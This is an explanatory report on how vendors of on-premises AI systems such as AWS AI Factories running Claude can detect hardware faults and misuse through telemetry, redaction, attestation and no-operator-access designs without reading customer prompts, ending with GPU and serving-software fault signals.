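# Monitoring on-premises AI deployments for faults and misuse without access to customer content

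## What does the vendor of an on-premises AI system still run, and what could it see?

An on-premises deployment of an AI model runs on hardware inside a facility that the customer owns or leases. Most organisations instead use large models by sending their staff's questions to a data centre that belongs to the model's maker or a cloud provider, and receiving the answers back. Whoever runs that data centre maintains the machines and, depending on contracts and policies, may also keep and read the questions. In an on-premises deployment, the text stays in the customer's facility, but an outside company may still operate and repair the equipment. Monitoring such a system means using the information that still reaches the outside company to work out whether the system functions properly and whether anyone is misusing it.

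Customers have only recently been able to run most of the most capable models on their own premises. Most of these models are closed, meaning that their makers do not release the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Customers therefore generally had to use them on machines that the maker or a cloud partner ran. In May 2026 Dell announced that Google's Gemini models would run on its servers in customers' own data centres, according to Computer Weekly's *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise datacentres*. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's models followed in December.

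### The AWS AI Factories offer

Claude and OpenAI's models are available on-premises through AI Factories, clusters of AI computers that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, installs in customers' data centres. Amazon launched AI Factories in December 2025 and compared them to "a private AWS Region" (a Region is an area of the world where AWS groups its own data centres). It added the models a year later. Amazon's announcement, *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), is dated 2 December, but some reports give 1 December. KBY Technologies, in *Claude On Premises* (2026), uses the earlier date because the news site TechCrunch placed the news on the Tuesday of Amazon's re:Invent conference.

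The customer provides floor space and electricity, and also cooling, according to *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter, 2026). AWS supplies everything else: the chips (its own Trainium or Nvidia's graphics processors), networking, storage and software. It estimates that a working installation takes three to six months from the handover of a finished data centre. AWS then runs the system, and states in its published answers to customers' questions, which predate the Claude launch, that only its own personnel may operate the infrastructure and services. A customer can ask for local staff of a particular nationality or security clearance, and can arrange to monitor and audit access to its data, but it cannot maintain its AI Factory itself.

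*AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Anthropic's flagship Fable available in a limited number of regions. AWS offers "Anthropic Claude and OpenAI models" on its product page without naming the OpenAI models, and Business Quarter reports that availability varies by location. Programs reach all of these models through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that also handles requests to models in the cloud, so a team that already builds on Bedrock has little code to rewrite.

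Inference, which means running a trained model to produce an answer, happens on chips in the customer's data centre. Prompts and responses stay inside the customer's security perimeter, and Amazon says that model providers have no access to them. *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始、自社のデータセンター内で最先端AIを実行可能に* (HeadTopics, 2026) describes Anthropic's diagram of the system, which also places automated safety checks and any retained data inside the data centre. Management and software updates pass through an AWS Region outside it.

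### What crosses the boundary

An on-premises AI system involves three parties with different interests. The developer, such as Anthropic, made the model. The operator, which is AWS in an AI Factory, runs the equipment. The customer is the organisation that uses the model. "Vendor" covers both developer and operator where the difference between them does not matter. An AI Factory can have more than one customer, since AWS lets a "trusted community", such as several agencies of one government, share it while keeping their accounts apart.

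Engineers split the system into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane takes in a prompt, runs the model and returns a response. The control plane manages the data plane by installing updates, setting permissions and changing configurations. In an AI Factory, the data plane runs on site, while customers manage their resources through the web console and programming interfaces of a "parent" Region elsewhere.

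Some data can leave an on-premises system through the customer's own choices. AWS keeps training and inference inside the AI Factory "unless you explicitly choose to integrate with AWS Region services", which include its S3 storage. It also advertises easy access from the AI Factory to databases in the parent Region. A programmer who saves the model's answers in one of those databases sends them off site, regardless of what the hardware guarantees. Where an application processes data can also be a setting that someone has to choose. According to Infobae, customers can configure Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and its office assistant Claude Cowork so that processing takes place on their own site.

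The kind of data that travels matters as much as where it goes. Content means prompts, responses, uploaded files, the inputs and outputs of any tools the model uses, and anything from which someone could rebuild them. An error report that quotes the sentence on which the software failed is therefore content, even if it arrives in a file of diagnostics. Service data are records about how the system runs: temperatures, error codes, latency (the delay before an answer), software versions, and counts of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Engineers call service data telemetry when the site sends them to the vendor automatically.

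Vendors use their own terms for this distinction. Anthropic's documentation for *Claude Platform on AWS*, a cloud service, describes Anthropic as "the data processor for inference inputs and outputs", meaning that it handles this data on another's behalf. AWS processes "billing and identity metadata". Identity metadata would count as service data under the definition above, so service data need not be anonymous. *From developer desks to the whole organization*, HKU SPACE's guide to using Claude Cowork through Bedrock, gives a narrower list, saying that Anthropic receives "only aggregate telemetry", which includes token counts, the model's identifier and error codes. Both passages concern software that calls models in the cloud. A customer who points Cowork at an AI Factory would want to know whether the same telemetry still goes to Anthropic.

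The launch coverage of AWS's AI Factories did not settle what AWS can see. KBY Technologies advises customers to ask AWS which logs, metrics or telemetry leave the premises and where they go, and to keep the answer in writing. Part of the answer can be inferred from how AWS and the customer divide the work. AWS holds the list of accounts that may use the installation, because the customer's administrator grants access through AWS's tools. It knows the software versions because it installs them, and it has to measure whether the service is up because it guarantees levels of service. None of this requires reading a prompt, and AWS says its hardware gives its staff no means of reading one, a design known as no operator access. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) found no independent audit of that claim.

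### Four arrangements, from most reach to least

A vendor's access to a deployment depends mainly on who runs the machines and whether a network connects them to the vendor. AI Factories give the vendor an intermediate level of access.

| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Network link to the vendor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's cloud | Developer or cloud operator | Always | Claude Platform on AWS |
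| Vendor-operated equipment on the customer's site | Operator | Yes, for management and updates | Claude in an AWS AI Factory |
| Disconnected site | Customer, or operator staff on site | None | Northrop Grumman's air-gapped servers |
| Open weights run by the customer | Customer | None needed | Amazon Ergo |

Even in the cloud, a model's developer may not see customer content. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the models and handles the content. On Bedrock, AWS runs them, and the developer may not be involved. Amazon (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock in September 2026 and told customers that they need not agree to share data with OpenAI. A month earlier, it had done the same with two OpenAI cybersecurity offerings, open only to eligible customers, and said that their design lets nobody read prompts or outputs. Monitoring for misuse without seeing content is therefore already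 a problem in the cloud, even for models with an unusual ability to find security flaws.

When the equipment moves to the customer's site, the vendor no longer possesses the building but keeps most of its other powers. Cornelißen compares the arrangement to a cage that the customer has brought into its own house while AWS and Anthropic keep the key. The customer gets new Claude models when they reach ordinary AWS Regions. The vendors decide which countries get Fable. If Anthropic retires a model or a government bans its export, the customer has no say. This dependence helps with monitoring, because the vendor needs a working connection to deliver updates, and the same connection can carry telemetry.

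A disconnected, or air-gapped, site has no network link to the vendor. The vendor learns only what somebody carries out of the building, such as a support bundle, a package of logs and diagnostics that staff assemble to get a problem solved. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs AI models on air-gapped servers, according to a September 2026 report by The Information cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Those models are open, so running them requires no contact with a developer. Closed models are a harder case. Cornelißen notes that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes any way of running Claude without a network. Gemini runs on Dell's servers through Google Distributed Cloud, Google's product for running its cloud software on customers' premises. Whether an installation is vendor-operated or disconnected depends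 on whether it keeps a link to Google, which Computer Weekly's report does not cover.

Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot watch for faults or misuse in copies it does not operate, or withdraw them. Amazon released one such model, Ergo, in the same week as the Claude announcement, and customers can run it on their own servers, as ETV Bharat reported in *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). Cornelißen recommends open models to organisations that must be able to carry on if a vendor stops serving them. A developer worried about misuse would object to that same independence. It also limits any monitoring scheme, because a customer who finds a closed model's terms too intrusive can switch to an open one.

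### Why customers keep their content to themselves

The first organisations to show interest in on-premises Claude have legal reasons. Gökhan Gökçay of the Turkish bank Akbank told Amazon that Turkish rules require banks to keep their systems and data in the country. Forlex, a Brazilian company that makes software for lawyers, pointed to law firms' professional duty of confidentiality. In many countries, legal privilege also protects what clients tell their lawyers from disclosure in court. The state-controlled oil company Petrobras cited digital sovereignty, but Infobae quotes its head of cloud architecture as saying that the company is still exploring the idea.

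Other customers have secrets that no statute requires them to keep. *Şirketler artık yapay zeka modellerini kendi veri merkezlerinde çalıştırabilecek* (DonanımHaber, 2026) repeats Anthropic's examples: chipmakers' designs, financial firms' trading strategies, and governments' cyber defence work.

These reasons do not all rule out the same things. A rule on data location restricts where information may go, so on its own it would not stop an on-site program from scanning prompts, or even a vendor's employee from reading them on a screen in the customer's building. Confidentiality and trade secrecy restrict who may know the information, so an outside reader is a problem even on site. A bank and a law firm could therefore buy identical equipment but need quite different limits on monitoring.

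Cornelißen points out that AWS and Anthropic are American companies, subject to the CLOUD Act, a US law that can give American authorities access to data that a US company controls. In their announcements, the vendors do not address the legal question of how far the act applies to a machine that AWS operates but says it cannot read.

Before December, customers with such worries relied mostly on contracts. Under zero data retention, a vendor does not keep prompts and responses after it has processed a request. The vendor still receives the content, though, and the customer has to trust it not to keep any. The Register, which Cornelißen quotes, called zero data retention "a promise rather than a technical barrier". Vendors can also change the promise, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it altered its policy for Fable so that it could retain customer data. Anthropic said it did this to make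 sure that nobody was misusing the model.

The consequences showed up in September. Tom's Hardware, summarising The Information's reporting, describes a large US utility that dropped a test of whether Fable could run its core power infrastructure because Anthropic would not agree to zero data retention that it could not later revoke. Nvidia, citing the lack of the same guarantee, limited Fable to work without sensitive data and uses an in-house system for the rest. The drug company Novo Nordisk still uses Claude for some tasks but bans employees from giving it proprietary data. An AI Factory addresses part of this concern, because Anthropic's diagram shows any data the system retains staying in the customer's data centre.

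It does less to address a second complaint in the same reporting, which concerns service data. The telecoms company C Spire has contracts that forbid OpenAI and Anthropic to train models on its data but let both collect technical usage data. C Spire believes this includes which applications its models connect to, and worries that the companies can observe what a model does between responses. OpenAI told The Information that it uses such metadata "to better understand how our services are used" and does not train on models' intermediate reasoning. Anthropic said it aggregates and anonymises what it collects. C Spire complained that neither company explains itself clearly.

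Tom's Hardware reports secondhand what C Spire believes the vendors collect, which is weaker evidence than a finding, but the suspicion is reasonable. Suppose a vendor can see that a company's model has just been linked to a database of patents, and that its legal department's token count tripled in the week before a merger. The vendor has learned something about the company without reading any content. Customers may therefore still limit how much telemetry they accept after content is removed, because every additional field that might help a vendor spot trouble also reveals a little more about the customer's business.

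### Why the vendor needs some view anyway

In an AI Factory, only AWS staff may operate the equipment. AWS promises to meet the standards of its own Regions and backs that promise with service agreements. If a chip starts to fail, the customer cannot replace it, and AWS can do so only if it knows about the fault. A customer could in principle ask AWS to install the machines and then stop monitoring them, but nobody would then be able to keep them running.

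The model's developer has its own stake in an on-premises deployment. A closed model's weights are its developer's main asset, and on-premises deployment puts them in someone else's building. Amazon says AWS had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before Claude could be deployed on site. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that AWS's new generation of security hardware was one reason Anthropic agreed. The public, at least, also holds the developer responsible for how well the model performs and what people do with it.

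The vendor is concerned with faults and misuse. A fault is an unintended failure of hardware, software or model quality, such as a dead memory chip, a bad update, or a model that still replies promptly but gives worse answers than before. Misuse is using the model to cause serious harm, whether by the customer, an insider acting against the customer's wishes, or someone with stolen credentials.

The vendor and the customer both want faults fixed. The customer will notice many of them first and has every reason to report them, and if service data aren't enough, it can choose to share a sample of content to get the problem fixed. The vendor can't count on the same cooperation with misuse, because the person with the most to hide may be the one who decides what data the vendor receives. Misuse can also look like normal use in service data. A model that helps to plan a break-in to a computer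 network may run at normal temperature, return no errors and use an ordinary number of tokens. OpenAI reported in December 2026 that JPMorgan Chase uses its cybersecurity models on Bedrock for penetration testing, which means attacking the bank's own systems to find weak points. A thief with a stolen password might type much the same requests. The difference is whether the user has permission, which is hard to tell even from the full text of a conversation.

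Can a vendor find and repair faults in a frontier model on a customer's premises without access to content? And can anyone detect serious misuse there if the vendor is not allowed to read prompts or responses?

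## How does remote support keep content from leaving the site?

Companies that sell storage and servers have long maintained equipment in customers' buildings. Each machine regularly sends its maker a report on its own health, a practice known as "call-home", and the maker ships a part or opens a repair case when a report shows trouble. Because the disks may hold a customer's most sensitive files, these companies had to monitor the machine without learning about the files. The vendor of an on-premises AI system can use the same methods, but needs to take more care with records that a disk array does not produce, such as the number of tokens in each prompt.

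### From the server to the vendor

Suppose a law firm runs a model on its own premises, and a server fails while the model is processing a document about a secret takeover bid. The vendor needs to know that the server failed and why, but does not need the name of the target company.

A program on the server reads sensors, counters and logs, and puts the readings into a record with named fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides free software for this. Its Collector sits between the programs that produce telemetry and the system that receives it. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring tools, says the Collector can filter and redact data before it leaves the customer's environment.

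The filtering starts with a fixed list of permitted fields. OpenTelemetry's *Redaction Processor* describes a component that deletes every field not on the list, then masks any remaining value that matches a list of forbidden values. If a programmer later adds a field called "last prompt", this filter deletes it, whereas a filter that only blocked known problems would let it through until somebody noticed. The project still rates the component as alpha for logs and metrics and beta for traces (records that follow one request through the system), so a vendor would be wise to test it after every upgrade.

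The list permits fields by name, but a permitted field can hold anything. If "error message" is on the list and the server writes "cannot read: offer of €41 per share", the price leaves the site. A search for forbidden patterns would catch a credit card number, which has a recognisable form, but an offer price looks like any other number. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* warns that the software cannot work out what is sensitive in a particular setting, so whoever installs it must decide.

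Removing free text altogether is safer. The server sends only a code, such as "error 2107", which the vendor looks up in a catalogue to find "document reader ran out of memory". Apple applies a strict version of this rule in Private Cloud Compute, the servers it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple says these machines have no general-purpose logging and can send out only logs and measurements whose structure it specified and reviewed in advance. This makes unforeseen failures harder for engineers to diagnose, because the catalogue has no entry for them.

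The filtered record next reaches a gateway, a program on the customer's network that collects telemetry from all the machines. Dell's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes the company's gateway as the only component that connects outward over the internet, while the servers behind it connect only to the gateway. The customer's firewall can then refuse every connection that starts outside, and the security team has one outbound route to monitor.

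"Outbound" only describes which side starts the connection. Once it is open, data can travel both ways, and Dell's technicians use it to reach the customer's machines. The storage company NetApp gives its staff more limited access. Albertson (2025), in *Security and privacy of NetApp telemetry data*, explains that the customer's system periodically checks an inbox at NetApp for instructions. These instructions, such as requests for a fresh report or a performance archive, come from a predefined list that the customer can review in full. A customer can check a short list of requests much more easily than it can predict what a technician will do in a live session.

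The customer also needs to see what it is sending. A NetApp command lists the exact contents of each message, and customers can have copies delivered to their own support team. Dell's gateway displays every transfer. TrueNAS, another storage product, has a command that returns the statistics it transmits. A security team can use copies like these to discover that a field is leaking content, although usually after the first leak. To catch the leak beforehand, the team would have to hold each record for inspection, which would delay fault reports.

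Finally, the gateway encrypts the record and sends it. NetApp stores its customers' reports in American data centres and keeps the raw messages for seven years unless a customer asks for deletion. It restricts access by job, but account teams have access and may use capacity and performance data for sales. Vendors commonly study service data for commercial reasons, at least in the storage industry.

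Stricter filtering makes support worse. NetApp customers can strip out network addresses, user IDs and the names of machines and volumes. This setting is off by default, and turning it on also removes or scrambles well over two hundred kinds of log and data file. Albertson advises customers to use it only for compliance reasons, because it disables most automatic case handling and lengthens repairs. By NetApp's own count, customers who use its call-home service have 60% fewer of the most serious support cases than those who don't, and their cases close 50% faster. Companies that switch the service on may also look after their systems better in other ways, so the service's own effect is probably smaller.

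### An example record with ten fields

The law firm's server might produce the following record before any filtering. The values are invented.

| Field | Value | Mark | What could leave the site instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip temperature | 71 °C | Safe | The value as it stands |
| Hardware error code | Memory error, chip 5 | Safe | The value as it stands |
| Software version | 4.2.1 | Safe | The value as it stands |
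| Time of request | 02:14:07.318 | Doubtful | The hour |
| Tokens in prompt | 18,432 | Doubtful | A range, or a daily total |
| Error message | "Cannot read: offer of €41 per share" | Doubtful | A code from a fixed catalogue |
| File name | Heron_takeover_v3.docx | Doubtful | The file type |
| Prompt hash | 9f2c…e1 | Doubtful | Nothing, or a hash made with the customer's key |
| Crash dump | 40 gigabytes of memory | Doubtful | A list of the functions that were running |
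| First line of prompt | "Summarise our offer for…" | Content | Nothing |

An error message that quotes a document counts as content and has to stay on site. Programmers tend to leave error messages in because most are harmless.

A crash dump is a copy of a machine's memory at the moment of failure, which engineers use to see what the software was doing. On an AI server, that memory also holds the prompts in progress, the half-written answers and a cache of intermediate results from which a skilled person might rebuild parts of a prompt. It may also hold the model's weights, so the developer has its own reason to keep dumps on site. NetApp leaves the memory areas that contain customer data out of the dumps it collects. This works as long as the programmers know every place where customer data can end up, which is harder on an AI server because it copies text between several programs and chips.

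File names can reveal confidential information, such as the clients and deals that lawyers name files after. TrueNAS lists the names of files, directories and datasets as sensitive data that it never collects. NetApp is less strict. It encrypts identifying details when a report arrives, except those that a customer typed into a name, such as that of a storage volume. It asks customers not to put private information in names, which leaves the protection to whoever created the volume.

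A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and the same text always produces the same string. A vendor might want prompt hashes to see whether one particular prompt keeps crashing a server. Although nobody can compute the prompt from its hash, anyone can hash guesses and look for a match. OpenTelemetry warns that this makes hashes reversible in practice when the possible inputs are few and predictable. A six-digit employee number has only a million possible values, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second. A long, original prompt is much harder to guess, but someone who already had a copy could hash it and confirm that the customer had sent it to the model. The customer can prevent both attacks by mixing a secret key into the hash, and the vendor can still count repeats.

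Exact token counts are also a weak fingerprint, because few documents have exactly 18,432 tokens. Exact times show when the firm's takeover lawyers are working through the night, and an observer with the sizes and timings of many messages can sometimes infer their topics. Rounding reduces the risk, but engineers need some precision to make repairs. OpenTelemetry suggests dropping the day from a date, but an engineer then couldn't tell whether an error coincided with a dip in the power supply. A vendor could keep exact times for hardware events and round them for requests. In the law firm's case, the exact time of the memory error would still reveal when the request was running, because the error happened during the request.

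### When telemetry is not enough

Suppose error 2107 keeps returning at this site and the telemetry doesn't explain it. The vendor then asks for a support bundle. A program on site gathers the logs and settings from around the time of each failure, and a redaction tool removes names, addresses and free text. The customer's staff read the remaining material and release it to the vendor for that case only.

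A person reviewing a support bundle can recognise a client's name that pattern matching would miss. But the bundle may contain thousands of pages of log entries, and an administrator under pressure to fix a broken system will skim them. The firm can sometimes avoid the problem by inventing a document with the same length and format as the original, checking that it triggers the same error, and sending that instead. This suits faults in the software that reads documents, but is less likely to work if the error depends on what else the machine was doing at the time.

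Sometimes a support engineer has to look at the machine itself. Dell's engineers open a remote session through a portal that requires more than a password, and they need training and a manager's approval before they can use it. The gateway keeps an audit record that the customer can read. Customers can also use separate policy software from Dell to allow or block remote sessions, file transfers and other remote actions in advance. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox provides similar control for its cloud services. When a Microsoft engineer needs to access customer data to solve a support case, the customer receives a request and can reject it.

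These controls let the customer decide whether to grant access and keep a record of it, but they do not hide anything from an engineer the customer lets in. An engineer who opens the takeover document to find out why it crashes the document reader can see what it says. The customer may also feel pressure to grant access while its staff are waiting for the system to come back.

Some customers limit which engineers can support them. NetApp allows only American citizens working in the United States to access telemetry from systems owned by the US government. The similar option for local staff in an AI Factory may satisfy a ministry worried about foreign access, but it helps a law firm less, because a cleared engineer is still an outsider to the firm's clients.

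### No operator access

AWS instead removes the live session. It runs customers' software in virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, although several may share one physical server, the host. A program called a hypervisor divides the host between them. With a typical hypervisor, an administrator has full access to the system, including the virtual machines' memory.

AWS's hosts use a design called Nitro, described in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026). Separate cards handle networking and storage, a security chip guards against unauthorised firmware changes, and a minimal hypervisor offers no way to log in and type commands. AWS states that its staff and systems have no mechanism to log in to these hosts, read a virtual machine's memory, or read customer data on encrypted storage. The storage assurance covers only encrypted data, so customers should check that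 encryption is on.

Liguori explains in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that AWS staff maintain the machines through a small set of administrative commands. AWS checks and logs the use of these commands, and none of them can reach customer data. Staff can still monitor performance, fix bugs and install upgrades while the customer's work continues. The design therefore allows remote support that relies on service data, but it does not let an engineer explore a live machine. AWS has also written the access restrictions into its service terms, so violating them would be a breach of contract.

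*Public Report* (Redford, 2023) is the main outside review of these claims. AWS hired the British security consultancy NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022 to assess Nitro's design and specific security claims. NCC Group agreed with seven of AWS's statements about Nitro, including those on logins and stored data, and found no gaps "as a matter of design". That qualification matters because NCC Group did not review the implementation in depth or run practical tests. It interviewed senior Nitro engineers, read documents that AWS supplied and viewed others over a shared screen. The review is decent evidence that Nitro would keep AWS staff out if AWS built it as described, but much weaker evidence that AWS did so. It also predates AI Factories.

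In 2026 AWS added stronger evidence for one component, a small part of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). AWS used formal verification, which means mathematical proof about how a program behaves, to show that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data through this component. Wilson puts the computer-checked proof at 330,000 lines. It covers every possible sequence of the operations it deals with, not just the cases somebody thought to test.

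Those operations are the core ones that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, work correctly. AWS offers the component on machines with its Graviton5 processor. AI Factories run models on Trainium and Nvidia accelerators, so a customer would have to ask which of its machines have the proven component. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

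Nitro v7, which AWS announced in December 2026 along with on-premises Claude, is harder to assess because the launch coverage doesn't make clear what it adds to privacy. Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků* reports AWS's claim that v7 provides "zero operator access" for both Trainium and Nvidia chips, and that Bedrock applies the same policy while a model is answering. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that the isolation covers prompts, responses and uploaded files. But AWS had already claimed no operator access for AI Factories before it announced v7, and at the launch it mostly talked about speed. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes its chief executive, Matt Garman, on a bandwidth of 1.6 terabits per second, four times that of v6, and Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* describes v7 simply as a network card.

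Nitro protects a virtual machine from people outside it. A customer who rents a virtual machine chooses the software that runs inside, but with an AI service such as Bedrock, AWS writes the software that receives the prompt and passes it to the model, and this software has to read the prompt. AWS says that services built on Nitro machines inherit Nitro's protections, which should keep out an employee who tries to log in. Those protections would not stop a mistake in the service's own code from copying a prompt into an error log and sending the log out as telemetry.

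### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a customer or developer check which software a distant machine is running without relying on the machine's own report. The details differ between manufacturers, but the usual sequence is this:

1. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it, beginning with the firmware. A security chip records the hashes in a form that later software can add to but not erase.
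2. The checker, which may be a computer belonging to the customer or the developer, sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the recorded hashes and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip. The random number proves that the answer is new and not a recording of an old one.
4. The checker uses a certificate from the chip's manufacturer to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.
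5. The checker compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the checker releases something that the machine needs, such as the key that unlocks the model's weights. Otherwise the machine gets nothing.

Wilson describes attestation in similar terms, as a way to verify that only authorised code is running before releasing sensitive material. AWS has supported it since 2020 for Nitro Enclaves, which are sealed compartments for sensitive data, and since 2025 for its virtual machines more generally. In an on-premises deployment, the developer could withhold the weights from a machine with altered software, and the law firm could withhold its prompts. The developer could also confirm that a classifier on site was still running unaltered. An AI Factory customer would want to ask whether it can check the Bedrock software this way, since its prompts become readable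 there.

Attestation identifies the software a machine is running but doesn't show whether that software behaves well. If version 4.2.1 contains the mistake that copies prompts into error logs, attestation will correctly confirm that the machine is running version 4.2.1. That confirmation means little unless somebody has examined the version. Apple tries to make this possible by publishing its Private Cloud Compute server software for outside researchers and listing each release in a public log from which it cannot quietly remove entries. An iPhone will send a request only to servers that can prove they run a listed release. Apple could still publish a flawed release, but it could not send one user's requests to a special version without leaving a trace in the log.

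The checker also has to trust the chip's maker. In Nitro, AWS designs the security hardware and writes the software that the hardware measures. A dishonest AWS could in principle certify a false answer, and a customer could not detect this from the attestation alone.

### Sites with no connection

The methods described so far require a network link. Google sells a version of Google Distributed Cloud that never needs to connect to Google or the internet, and Google, a partner company or the customer can operate it. Microsoft offers "disconnected operations" for Azure Local, its system for running Azure services on a customer's own hardware. In both products, the control plane runs on site, so administrators use a local management system to do what they would otherwise do through the vendor's cloud.

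Customer staff then carry updates in by hand. The vendor packages and signs the new software. Someone at the customer downloads the package on a connected computer, checks the signature, scans for malicious code and copies the package to a drive that the site's rules permit. Staff inside the site install it on a few machines first and keep the old version in case something breaks. A connected site can receive an urgent security fix in hours, but a disconnected one may wait for the next approved delivery. Outside attackers have more trouble reaching a disconnected site, but the delay gives an insider more time to exploit a known flaw.

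Diagnosis works the same way in reverse. Alarms appear on screens in the building, and local staff deal with what they can. For harder cases, the machines can keep a history. Tenable's *12 - AutoSupport - Transport type*, a security check for NetApp equipment, notes that the system collects call-home reports and stores them locally even if the customer has switched off sending. Microsoft similarly lets administrators save logs on site and submit them later from a connected machine. The vendor studies the files, asks for more, and waits for another delivery. Each exchange can take days, so it helps if the vendor builds plenty of diagnostic tools into the product before it ships.

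A site with no outside network connection can't accidentally leak content through telemetry, but a drive used to take a support bundle off the site can leak just as much as a network connection. The customer still has to redact the bundle and read it, though in practice it has more time to do so because nobody expects an answer within minutes.

Attestation can work entirely inside the customer's building if the checker is there and has its own copy of the certificates and the list of approved software. The customer can then verify the machines, but the developer cannot tell from outside whether they still run the software it delivered unless someone regularly takes a signed attestation result out of the building.

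### The vendor still writes the updates

The customer may inspect the list of permitted fields, but a later software update can change what leaves the site. In many deployments, the same vendor supplies the telemetry collector, the filter, the gateway and the system they run on, and an update can change any of these. A signature on the update proves who made it, but doesn't protect against a mistake by the vendor or a government order requiring the vendor to add something.

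According to Liguori, NCC Group agreed that Nitro hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and that no AWS employee can put code on them directly. This is an obstacle to a single dishonest engineer, but AWS as a company still decides what to sign.

Hostile software could get content past even a good filter. Suppose the record reports a chip's temperature every second to a thousandth of a degree. Engineers don't need the last three digits, but those digits can take a thousand values, enough to hide about ten bits of information in each reading. Over an hour that adds up to roughly 36,000 bits, or about 700 words of text, in a field that everyone would mark as safe. There is no evidence that any vendor does this, and a company caught doing it would lose its customers. Still, the possibility is a reason for the customer to round every number to the precision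 that repairs require.

Ordinary product decisions are more likely to cause trouble. Some of Dell's PowerEdge servers come with a component that sends telemetry directly to Dell and cannot route it through the customer's gateway. Dell requires customers to accept or decline the component at the time of sale, and advises those who need all data to leave through a single point to disable it. A customer that overlooked this choice could monitor its gateway carefully and still miss the telemetry that bypasses it.

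Customers who run their own equipment can put a filter from a different supplier between the vendor's software and the internet, and set it to reject any field they have not approved. They can compare the contents of messages before and after each update. They can also delay updates until someone has examined them, but then known security flaws stay open longer.

Customers have less ability to inspect the traffic leaving an AI Factory. It connects to its parent Region over AWS's own global network, so a customer cannot assume that the traffic passes through a gateway it controls. If the customer can see only encrypted traffic, it can measure how much data leaves but not read it. A bank or law firm could use AWS's offer of access audits to ask for a readable copy of every outgoing record, and for notice before AWS adds a field. It could also ask AWS to open the Bedrock software to outside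 inspectors, as AWS plans to do with the isolation engine, because that software reads the prompts.

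## Which hardware and serving faults show up in service data?

Most hardware faults show up in service data as a number or a code that contains nothing a customer typed, so the vendor loses little by not seeing customer content. An AI server usually holds four or eight graphics processors (GPUs), each with its own memory, and fast links let them run one model together. A GPU can overheat, its memory can develop bad cells, a link can lose data, and the software that passes requests to the GPU can crash. The fullest public documentation covers Nvidia's GPUs. In an AI Factory built on AWS's own Trainium chips, AWS would need equivalent readings from those chips.

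### Signals from the chips

Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager program checks each GPU's readings against fixed rules while the GPU keeps working. Nvidia's *Health Monitoring* lists the rules. Some set thresholds. For example, the program raises a warning if a GPU has to resend more than eight messages in a minute over PCIe, its connection to the rest of the server. Other rules respond to Xid codes, numbers that Nvidia's driver writes to the server's log when something goes wrong. Nvidia's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* recommends an action for each code. Two studies of working clusters explain what the main codes mean in practice: *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) and one in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026).

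| Signal | Likely fault | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated corrected memory errors | A weak memory cell | Watch it; the GPU may switch to spare memory |
| Uncorrected memory error (Xid 48, 94 or 95) | Damage beyond automatic correction | Reset the GPU |
| Failed switch to spare memory (Xid 64) | Failing memory | Reset the GPU, and replace it if the error returns |
| High temperature with a slowed clock | Poor cooling or airflow | Repair the cooling |
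| Forced power reduction, or unreadable power use | Power supply or sensor | Inspect the server |
| Link errors between GPUs (Xid 74 or 149) | A bad link or switch | Reset, then repair |
| GPU unreachable (Xid 79) | Often a loose connection | Reboot or repair the server |
| Illegal memory access (Xid 13 or 31) | Usually a software bug | Restart the model software |

A single memory error may not matter, because GPU memory stores extra check bits, known as error-correcting code, that let the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two. If errors recur at the same address, the GPU can replace that row of memory with a spare. *Story of Two GPUs* examined Delta, an American research supercomputer, and found that this replacement worked about half the time on its older A100-generation GPUs. When it failed, the GPU could sometimes still confine the damage to one program. Overall, the GPU stayed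 in use after about 71% of double-bit errors. There were only 32 such errors, so the percentages are rough.

A single failing part can produce a high error count. One GPU on Delta produced 99% of the most serious kind of memory error, in which the damage can spread to several programs. One such error persisted for 17 days and filled the log with more than a million duplicate entries. A vendor that receives only a site's total could mistake one bad GPU for a widespread problem, so each record needs a serial number or other stable label for the GPU.

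Nvidia explains that a "Healthy" result means only that no enabled rule found an incident in the stored readings, not that the GPU can carry a full load. Proving that it can requires an active test, and somebody has to take the GPU out of service to run one.

### Signals from the serving software

An inference engine is the program that runs the model, and a replica is one running copy of the model, spread over one or more GPUs. A request first waits in a queue. The engine then processes the whole prompt and generates the answer one token at a time. The time to first token therefore includes both the time in the queue and the time spent processing the prompt.

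The engine caches intermediate results in GPU memory, and the cache grows with the length of the conversation. Once memory is full, new requests have to wait. The vendor sees memory use near its limit, then a longer queue and a longer time to first token, and finally timeouts. A faulty server instead tends to slow down one replica while the others handle similar traffic normally.

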